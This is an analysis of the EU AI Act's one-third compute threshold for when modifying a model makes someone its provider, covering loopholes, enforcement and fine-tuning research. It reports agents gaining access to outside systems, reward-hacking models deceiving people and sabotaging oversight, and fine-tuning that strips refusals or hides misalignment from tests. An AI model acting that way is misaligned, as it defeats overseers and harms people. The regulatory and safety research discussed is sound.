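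Such a model would probably still fall under the rules if it specialised in code. In its 2025 draft, the AI Office suggested that a model trained only on code might not be general-purpose, but it dropped that example from the final guidelines, which treat code as a form of text. A model built on a general-purpose base would probably keep much of the base's range of abilities anyway.

#### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

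Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third threshold with a fixed one. For an original model with systemic risk, the fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

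These fallbacks are usually much stricter than the ordinary rule. If Meta had kept its figures secret, a firm modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have reached the limit after about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5.2 trillion.

The difference is larger for a big model just outside the systemic-risk class. The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The fallback threshold for an ordinary model is 63 times lower, and a firm would reach it after training on about 80 billion tokens. Two firms could therefore do the same work on similar models, and one would become a provider only because its model's original developer had published less.

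A modifier therefore has good reason to find or estimate the original model's training compute. If the weights are open, it can count the parameters, but it still needs to know how many tokens the developer trained the model on. The original developer has no similar incentive to help, except perhaps to make its model more attractive to build on.

#### How accurate the estimates must be

The Commission allows an overall error of 30% in each estimate, as long as the provider uses its best judgement and documents its assumptions. This tolerance is sensible for one very large training run, where the provider may have to report before training ends. It is harder to accept in a ratio of two estimates, because they can be wrong in opposite directions.

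Suppose a modifier reports using exactly a third of the original model's compute, but both compute figures could be off by 30% in either direction. The true ratio could be as low as (0.7 ÷ 1.3) × ⅓, or about 0.18, if the modifier used less than estimated and the original used more. It could be as high as (1.3 ÷ 0.7) × ⅓, or about 0.62, if the errors run the other way.

The 2025 draft was stricter and presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The wider margin probably does little harm while most modifiers use a fraction of 1%. It would matter in a dispute over a firm that reported 30%, just under the one-third threshold, and had an incentive to estimate low.

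### Why the line is a share of the original

The Commission first proposed fixed thresholds. Under the April 2025 draft, a modifier would take on the ordinary duties once it used a third of 10^22 FLOP, the amount of compute the AI Office then considered necessary to make a model general-purpose. A higher threshold applied to the duties for systemic risk.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
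|---|---|---|
| Threshold for ordinary duties | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original's training compute |
| Threshold for systemic-risk duties, if the original already has systemic risk | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original's training compute |
| Original without systemic risk, but a combined total above 10^25 FLOP | The modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties if it can be expected to know the original's compute | No specific rule |
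| Large changes by the original provider | Can create a distinct model | Remain part of the same model |

The draft guidelines set a fixed threshold for ordinary duties that was very low for large models. A firm would have reached it after training Llama 3.1 405B on about 1.2 billion tokens, whereas a firm modifying a one-billion-parameter model could have used 500 billion. Under the final guidelines, reaching the threshold for the Llama model takes more than 4,000 times as much text as under the draft.

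The European Commission says it made the change because training compute grows with model size, and it wanted to treat models equally regardless of their number of parameters. Training on the same text takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore catch a modest modification to a large model and miss a much more extensive one to a small model.

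The relative threshold achieves this, but it treats models differently depending on how much text their developers trained them on. The Commission's annex describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion. A modifier would reach the threshold after training the larger model on 1.1 trillion tokens or the smaller one on 12 trillion. Developers now often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run, which also lets modifiers do more training before they reach the threshold.

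The Commission expects a change of this size to justify new duties for three reasons. The model's properties are likely to have changed enough that regulators and customers need new documentation. The modifier will have used a lot of data, which makes the copyright policy and the summary of training content relevant. And if the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect that risk.

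These are reasonable grounds for regulating a modifier that uses a third of the original compute, but they don't show that a modifier using a tenth should be exempt. The Commission offers no experiment or calculation to support the one-third figure. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking", since few modifications may meet it now and more will as modifiers spend more on training. It may also revise its approach as the technology and market develop.

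### Who is making the change?

The one-third test applies only to someone who is separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. This is easy to establish when a firm downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines. It is less clear when a customer uploads examples to a fine-tuning service, because the customer chooses the data but the host does the training and keeps the modified model.

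In a footnote, the Commission proposes to decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer of the original developer's service never controls the weights, so the developer may count as the one modifying the model. The customer would then have no duties as a model provider, regardless of how much training it ordered, and the developer would have to cover the derivative in its own documentation and risk assessment.

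This division of labour seems fair because the developer can inspect the training data and shut the derivative down. It works less well when an independent cloud company offers fine-tuning of someone else's open-weight model. The cloud company might then be the modifier for thousands of jobs whose purpose it doesn't know, although almost all of them would use far less than a third of the original model's compute.

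#### The original provider's own changes

The rule is different for original providers. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, in which the developer builds the model's general abilities from a large amount of data. Anything that the provider, or someone acting for it, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release and regardless of how much fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is involved.

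A provider could therefore double the compute behind its own model without creating a new one, while an outsider that added 34% would create one. One defense of this difference is that the provider already has duties that last throughout the model's life. It must keep the documentation current, apply its copyright policy to new training and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. An outsider may have no duties until its modification reaches the one-third threshold.

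The lifecycle rule also avoids the problem of approvals lapsing with every update. But it works only because the Act imposes continuing duties. If a licensing regime copied the rule without requiring the provider to test each important update, one approval could cover a model that had changed greatly since it was approved.

The Commission expects providers to reassess systemic risk before key decisions in a model's lifecycle. Providers that have not signed its voluntary code of practice, a set of commitments for meeting the Act's duties, may also have to give the AI Office more detailed information about their modifications.

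It is still unclear whether a provider that trains an existing model on another 10 trillion tokens of general text is developing the old model further or starting a new large pre-training run. Under the April draft, a provider's own changes could create a distinct model if they exceeded the same fixed thresholds that applied to outsiders. The final text removed those thresholds without replacing them.

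### Changes that escape the test

The test compares one modification with one original, so it can miss changes that matter only in combination. Suppose three firms modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the compute used to train the version it received. The final model has taken about 2.2 times the original's compute (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), yet no firm has reached the one-third threshold. A single company could try to stay below the threshold in the same way by splitting one long training run into three "modifications".

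The Commission would have a good argument against a company that split its training to avoid the rules, because the governing test concerns the change in the model, not the length of a training run. The argument is weaker against three unrelated firms that each modified the model in turn. The guidelines contain no rule for adding their contributions together, and they don't specify whether the third firm's "original model" is the one at the start of the chain or the version it downloaded.

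#### Crossing 10^25 in two steps

The test also creates a problem for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. But the second firm has used only 31% of the original's compute, so it does not meet the one-third criterion for becoming a provider.

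The original developer had no duty to assess systemic risk, because its own model was below the threshold, and it does not become responsible for what an unrelated firm did later. On the one-third criterion alone, the modified model would belong in the stricter class, but no one would have to carry out the duties. If the original developer had done the same extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission.

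The AI Office had anticipated this. Under the second condition in its April draft, a modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original's compute. The AI Office explained that without this condition, nobody would have assessed the risks. The final guidelines omit it without explanation.

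The gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier can't bring the total above 10^25 FLOP without using more than a third of the original's compute. Near the top of the range, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1% more compute to cross 10^25.

The Commission could still rely on its governing test and argue that moving a model into the stricter class is a significant change in systemic risk. That argument would be easier to defend for the model with 31% more compute than for the one with 1% more, because the smaller modification might have had no noticeable effect. In either case, the modifier could reply that it had stayed below the threshold in the Commission's FAQ.

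Merging models creates a similar gap with almost no training. Someone might average the weights of two models of the same design, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission counts both models' training compute towards the merged model's cumulative compute, giving 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It doesn't explain whether the second model's training compute also counts as compute "used for the modification" of the first. If that compute doesn't count, the person who merged them has used almost no compute for the modification.

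#### Proposals to close the gaps

To deal with splitting, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning should count towards a regulatory threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They wrote the proposal for a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. The proposal covers when fine-tuning counts towards that total, so it doesn't by itself determine who becomes a provider.

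They chose 15% by asking how much extra training produces a detectable improvement. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and in the research they use, loss falls predictably as compute rises. They calculate that a 2% reduction in loss is large enough to distinguish from chance and takes about 14.4% more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

By the same formula, a third more compute reduces the loss by about 4%. The Commission's threshold therefore corresponds to an improvement roughly twice the smallest that this method can detect. This comparison assumes that the extra training is on general text. It gives little guidance about modifiers who train a model intensively on one skill or remove its safeguards, because such training can change a model a lot while barely changing its overall loss.

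The 15% rule would cover the model that went from 8 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, because its 31% addition would count towards the total. It would also stop a company from escaping by splitting its work into small steps. The rule would be harder to apply to a chain of unrelated firms, since the last firm would need to know how much compute every earlier one had used. Regulators could ask each firm to publish its figure with its model, but this would put a new duty on the small modifiers that the Commission wanted to exempt.

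Some methods also change a model more for the same compute. In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to an existing model and trains the larger version. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this uses 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of that size from scratch. They suggest lowering the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. Because expansion saves compute, a modifier using it could also change a model more before reaching the one-third threshold.

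A firm can also improve a model's results without training it, by using more computation on each request. This computation doesn't count towards the one-third threshold. For example, the firm might have the model attempt a problem many times and select the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The danger is limited because this is expensive at scale.

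### What a modifier above the line must do

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the limit in recital 109 applies to the documentation and also to the copyright policy and the public summary of training content, which cover only the data the modifier added. A modifier outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling the model in the EU, unless an exemption for open-source models applies.

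The documentation is a light burden for a company that has just used a third of a large model's training compute, since it would need most of the records anyway to manage its own work. It is harder to complete where it depends on the original model's documentation. A modifier can describe its own data and training method, but may be unable to explain a weakness that the model inherited.

The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The modified version is then presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its new provider takes on all the Article 55 duties described earlier. In the April draft, the AI Office had said explicitly that the modifier must assess the whole modified model afresh, using whatever information is available about the original. A fresh assessment is hard to avoid in practice, because evaluating the risk of a change requires running the changed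 model.

The new provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will. Firms normally reserve computing power well in advance, so the deadline can fall before training begins. For example, a firm that planned to train Llama 3.1 405B on 6 trillion more tokens would report about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and explain how it reached that figure.

The firm can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the stricter class. The Commission defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, so the standard rises as models improve. A derivative of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, might well fall short of it in late 2026. The firm cannot rely on its safeguards for this argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.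 The firm's duties continue while officials consider the case.

#### Models released before August 2025

The duties on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Under the lifecycle rule, this extra time also covers the original provider's later work on the same model. A company could therefore keep improving an old model until August 2027 without complying, while a competitor releasing a similar new model would have to comply at once.

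It is less clear whether outsiders get the extra time. Just before the guidelines appeared, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that outsiders should get it. The firm said that regulating a minor adjustment to a model that was still exempt would be "farcical". It also pointed out that a modifier could hardly explain its changes to a model's design when the original developer had not yet had to document that design.

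The one-third threshold resolves most of the first objection, since minor adjustments no longer make anyone a provider. The second objection remains unresolved, and Endal and colleagues listed the question as open in November 2025, four months after the guidelines appeared.

The text seems to favour the stricter answer, that modifiers get no extra time. The extra time covers a model's whole lifecycle, but the Commission doesn't count other people's modifications as part of that lifecycle. A firm whose modification of Llama 3.1 405B passed the one-third threshold in December 2026 would therefore probably have to comply immediately, while Meta would have until August 2027 to document the original. If a model's original developer has published no compute figure, the modifier may also have to use the lower fallback threshold.

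### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaching these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models.

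The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 providers had received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The recipients were companies that develop general-purpose models or put them on the market, not small businesses that use them through an online service.

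After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned both companies about agents that gained access to outside organisations' systems. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered those incidents.

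These cases involve large developers that regulators already knew about and that had voluntarily disclosed some information. Modifiers are harder to supervise. A firm that believes it is below the one-third threshold has no duty to notify the Commission or submit its calculation, even if it has misjudged the original model's compute or counted its own too narrowly. The AI Office would probably learn of the mistake only through a complaint, a whistleblower or the firm's own publicity about how much training it had done.

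## How much can a little further training change?

The one-third test rests on the premise that a modifier who uses more compute changes the model more. Since 2023, researchers have fine-tuned many models and measured how they changed. They did not set out to test a legal rule, but several trained different models on the same data, or the same model in different ways. Comparing their results gives a fair idea of how much of the change compute explains.

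### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and answers. Each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing like this appeared in the training data. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

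*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate in that work at about 20% of answers for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. OpenAI does not publish its training compute, but a rough comparison is possible for Qwen. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens. If each of the 6,000 examples had 1,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, the fine-tuning used 6 million tokens, or one part in three million of the original training. Reaching the one-third threshold would take a million times as much text.

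Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o several times, each time on 6,000 examples from a single field such as health, law or car maintenance, and then asked it 44 questions. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misbehaviour. After training on bad car advice, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect, although it involved the same number of examples and so took about the same compute.

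All of that advice was synthetic, and ordinary, human-written data seems much less dangerous. Wang and colleagues saw broad misbehaviour after training on such data only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The effect also varies a lot between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activity on a question could help predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it.

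#### The cheaper method did more damage

Drake and Eberstadt provide the most direct evidence against compute as a measure of change. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code in two ways, once updating all the weights and once training only a low-rank adapter, the small add-on described earlier. With the adapter, 3.4% of answers were both coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

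Training an adapter takes roughly a third fewer operations than full fine-tuning, because training does not compute updates for the frozen weights. In this experiment, then, the modification that used less compute changed the model's general behaviour more. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the adapter's limited room to learn. The easiest way for training to reduce the error, they say, is to strengthen a general tendency to misbehave that the model already contains. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn insecure coding without strengthening that tendency.

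The result doesn't mean that full fine-tuning is safe. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the model on openly harmful medical advice, about 24% of its answers were misaligned. They studied only one model family, and some of their results come from a single training run. The size of the effect evidently depends on both the data and the training method, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

#### How easily it reverses

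Wang and colleagues also tried to undo the damage by fine-tuning the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. About 120 examples brought misaligned answers down to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead brought them down to 0.5%. This is good news for anyone who has to repair a model, but it is a problem for a compute threshold, because the repair added compute while bringing the model closer to the original.

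Later studies suggest that the repair is less reliable than it looked. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore normal behaviour, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

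Rao and colleagues also saw little sign of emergent misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests, because it mostly affects answers to harmless questions. A regulator that only checked whether a derivative still refused dangerous requests could easily miss it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found another way misalignment can stay hidden in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its answers to the usual questions looked normal. When the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling code, 0.41% were misaligned, which is low but about ten times the rate on the usual questions.

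A version of GPT-4o further trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when questions were in a code-like format, but less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions. The regulator could therefore rerun its original tests on this derivative and find almost nothing wrong.

### Weaker refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment mostly comes from bad training data, which a careful firm can try to avoid, but ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a common set of general instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, 31.8% of the model's answers to 330 harmful instructions received the highest harmfulness score.

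Further passes did not necessarily make the models worse, and adding 500 safety examples to the data reduced the rate to 19.7%. A malicious modifier needed far less compute. Training on ten hostile examples, at a cost of under $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. Even small amounts of harmless data can do severe damage, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 such examples were enough.

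GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, but newer models have the same weakness. *SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of model and subject, each with one pass of adapter training on harmless data. The table gives each model's original refusal rate, averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, and the change in percentage points after training.

| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
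|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on legal data cut them by 28 points in one Llama model and 36 in the other, which would give the firm that trained a model on legal documents to make an assistant for lawyers reason to worry.

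Compute explains almost none of this variation. After the same training recipe on code, the smaller Llama model lost 64.5 points and the Qwen model lost 0.3. All 16 modifications were tiny compared with the original training. Even a dataset of 100 million tokens, which is large for this kind of job, would be 0.0025% of the 4 trillion tokens on which Google trained the Gemma model, and a smaller share of the other three models' training data.

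A lower refusal rate is an imperfect measure of danger. A model may refuse harmless requests too, and a small model that agrees to help with something dangerous may not know enough to be useful. Results also vary between tests. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests on one test and 22.1% on another, so either test alone would mislead a regulator.

Restoring a model's refusals can also take almost no compute. One repair method in *SafeTune* edits the weights directly, using the difference between two existing models. It takes seconds and needs no further training of the damaged model, although the reference models had to be trained first. After the code training, it raised the smaller Llama model's refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0%. This large change in behaviour would add almost nothing to the compute the Commission counts.

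#### Models that people have actually published

Controlled experiments show what further training can do, but not how often it does so in the derivatives people download. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public models on 15 benchmarks. In the group related to Llama 3.2 1B, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below those of Meta's own instruction-trained version. That average includes the base model, which predates Meta's instruction training and so is not a derivative of the instruction-trained version. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points.

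Individual results varied widely around the average. One derivative lost 14.2 points on safety and another gained 6.2. In a second group, built on Qwen3 1.7B, safety did not fall on average, and the main problem was that models refused too many harmless requests. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their figures are not representative of all public derivatives. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that fine-tuning usually ruins a model's safety.

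Medical fine-tuning has similarly mixed effects on safety. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B did worse than the original on all six safety measures. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical fine-tunes became consistently safer while three others became less safe. All of these developers were trying to build medical models, so a regulator who knew a modifier's purpose still would not know whether the model had become more or less safe.

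### Gains in ability

The Commission's governing test also asks whether a modification significantly changes what a model can do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a useful way to measure this. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement:

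compute-equivalent gain = *C′* ÷ *C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the original model, and *C′* is the compute needed to train an unmodified model that performs as well as the improved one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP. If a small modification makes it perform as well as an unmodified model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results to calculate the gain from a range of techniques. Most gains were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original compute. The table shows some of their estimates.

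| Modification | Share of original training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | None | More than 9 on many benchmarks |
| Training it to look up answers with a web browser | About 0.01% | More than 13 on factual questions |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | About 0.05% | More than 26 on a maths test |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | About 0.1% | More than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates |
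| Training it to follow instructions | About 0.31% | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests |
| Training it on carefully cleaned science and maths text | About 10% | About 5 on science, more than 67 on maths |

Every modification in the table falls below the one-third threshold. Using an extra third of the original compute for more of the same general training would produce a gain of at most about 1.33. A modification that uses little compute can therefore produce a far larger gain on a particular task than the Commission's threshold would suggest.

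These figures are easy to overstate. A gain of 20 on a maths test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because ordinary training improves performance on almost every task, while most of these techniques help with only a few. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. The models also date from 2023. Developers now routinely train models to follow instructions and use tools before release, so an outsider who repeated that training would gain much less.

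#### New abilities or old ones?

Pistillo and Villalobos raise a further objection to treating fine-tuned models as new. They report a general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, and cite two studies of models' internal workings in which it strengthened existing mechanisms and rarely created new ones. On this view, a model that becomes good at maths after light training had already learned most of the maths, and the training only made it better at using what it had learned.

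Whether fine-tuning created an ability or only made it easier to use matters for deciding who is responsible. If the original model already had the ability, its developer could in principle have found it through more thorough testing, and there is less reason to treat the modifier as the maker of something new. The distinction matters less for misuse, because an attacker who can get useful help from the derivative but couldn't from the original is better off either way.

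Fine-tuning can also reduce general ability. Excluding the base model, the public Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested scored on average about 9 points lower than the original on knowledge and reasoning. Many modifiers seem to have traded some general ability for better performance on their own task.

### Where a compute threshold goes wrong

A compute threshold can miss important modifications or catch unimportant ones, though the evidence for the first error is much stronger. Training on a few thousand examples can make a well-behaved model recommend crime, and a few hundred can sharply reduce its refusals. Modest training can also produce large gains on particular tasks. Endal and colleagues report that critics raised this problem during the Commission's consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged it.

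It is less clear whether these cases are errors under the Commission's governing test. A model with 3 billion parameters that no longer refuses harmful requests probably poses no systemic risk, because it contains too little knowledge. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are much larger, but OpenAI keeps their weights and so probably remains responsible for its customers' versions.

The serious case is an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can fine-tune privately. None of the experiments above used an open-weight model of that size. Large models are probably not immune, since emergent misalignment was more common in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. But the experiments don't show how much emergent misalignment would add to systemic risk, which also depends on what the model can do and who uses it.

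Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment in the Qwen model used about one part in three million of the original compute, so even a 1% threshold would be 30,000 times too high. A threshold low enough to catch that modification would also cover nearly every legal assistant and customer-service bot built by fine-tuning, most of which seem harmless.

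There is much less evidence about modifications that cross the line without adding risk, because few outsiders have trained somebody else's model on that scale. But examples are easy to construct. Suppose a library takes a small model trained on a trillion tokens and trains it on 35 billion tokens of old newspapers, going through them ten times. Each pass counts towards training compute, so the total is equivalent to 350 billion tokens, or 35% of the original, and the library becomes a provider. Its model knows more about local history, may have lost some general ability, and is unlikely to be more dangerous.

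This error would be a small burden on the library, since the duties for an ordinary model are light. It would be much worse for a firm that did similarly harmless work on a model with systemic risk.

The compute used to modify a model does give some indication of how much the model has changed. Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or when the model runs. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, more corrective training removed more of the misbehaviour. Within a single training run, more compute usually means more change, at least for a while. But this relationship does not hold when a regulator compares modifiers who use different data, methods and models, as the one-third test requires.

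### Is reinforcement learning moving more modifications over the line?

Reinforcement learning could make the threshold more relevant because it can use far more compute than an ordinary fine-tune. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts the compute used to generate sample answers as well as the compute used for training, and notes that two runs with the same number of updates can therefore use different amounts.

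The leading developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the clearest figures come from small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to split a fixed compute budget between ordinary training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million.

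Those figures are shares of total compute, whereas the one-third test compares the modification's compute with the original model's. A 20% share equals 25% of the original compute, below the threshold, while a 28% share equals about 39%, above it. If a developer released a base model without reinforcement learning and another firm added the best amount of it, the second firm could become the provider of a new model. The modification would deserve the attention, since on these estimates it would improve the model's reasoning more than spending the same compute on further ordinary training.

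Crossing the line is harder if the original developer has already done reinforcement learning. If that took 28% of the original model's compute, an outsider would have to use about 20% more compute on reinforcement learning than the original developer did. A few well-funded companies might do this to build specialist products, as Cursor may have done with Composer 2. The evidence for the trend towards larger shares also comes from models hundreds of times smaller than those companies now build on, so the trend may not continue at the same rate.

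Firms near the threshold will have trouble telling which side they are on. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, gives training compute by stage using the Commission's hardware method. It estimates that the hardware ran at 85% of peak speed during continued pre-training, give or take about 1 percentage point. For the two stages of reinforcement learning, the estimates are 35%, give or take 16.5 points, and 56%, give or take 19 points. The reinforcement learning margins are about 47% and 34% of the estimates, and both exceed the 30% error that the Commission allows.

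The developer also ran 32 extra chips throughout each reinforcement-learning stage to host a model that scored the answers, and it included those chips in its count. Another firm might leave them out, reasoning that scoring does not directly update the weights. Two firms that did the same work could then report different totals.

Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour well before it uses a third of the original's compute. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers in narrow fields, and it became more broadly misaligned as training went on. In another of their experiments, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived people more often and was more likely to sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly misaligned.

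Reinforcement learning is therefore likely to push a few more specialist models over the threshold, mostly from companies that can afford a lot of computing power. It does little to bring in the many small modifiers. A firm that used a hundred times as much compute on reinforcement learning as the billion-token fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B would need would still use only 0.6% of the compute that trained the original.

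## What other tests for a new model exist?

Training compute is a poor guide to how a modification affects a model's behaviour, so researchers and legislators have proposed other triggers. These include the risk a modification creates, the change in the model's abilities, what the modifier knew, how much the modifier spent, and whether it offers the result to the public. Under most of the proposals, the modifier has to do the measuring.

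### Adding a risk check to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg consider two simple rules before proposing their own. A strict regulator could treat every fine-tune as substantial until the modifier's tests show that the model's risks have not materially changed. This fits the evidence on small fine-tunes, but many modifiers could not carry out the tests. A lenient regulator could treat small modifications as insubstantial by default, as the one-third test does, but would miss those that turn out to be dangerous.

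Hacker and Holweg propose a compromise, the compute and consequence scanning test. A modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or if a review of the likely consequences finds that the modification creates a major risk. Either condition is enough unless the modifier produces extensive evidence to the contrary. Hacker and Holweg concede that one-third may seem too high, but defend the threshold by arguing that the review always accompanies it.

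In a consequence scan, the modifier goes through everyone the modified model could affect and considers what might go wrong for them. The idea comes from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product can fail and ranking them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A scan takes much less work than a full set of statistical tests because the modifier can do most of it by thinking about the training data and intended use.

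If the scan finds a significant increase in any risk relevant under the AI Act, the modifier takes on the ordinary duties of a model provider. The heavier Article 55 duties apply only if the change relates to systemic risk. A modification that worsens one risk can still be insubstantial if it reduces several others that matter more for the product's purpose.

#### A small fine-tune and a retrieval system

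Hacker and Holweg describe a company that fine-tunes a model on a dataset containing several news reports of misconduct at one organisation. The model learns a false association and produces text accusing an innocent law professor of a crime. They conclude that the company becomes a provider even if the training used far less than a third of the original compute. A scan would have shown beforehand that news about real people could lead the model to produce false statements about them. The same amount of training on machinery data would usually create no new duties for the company.

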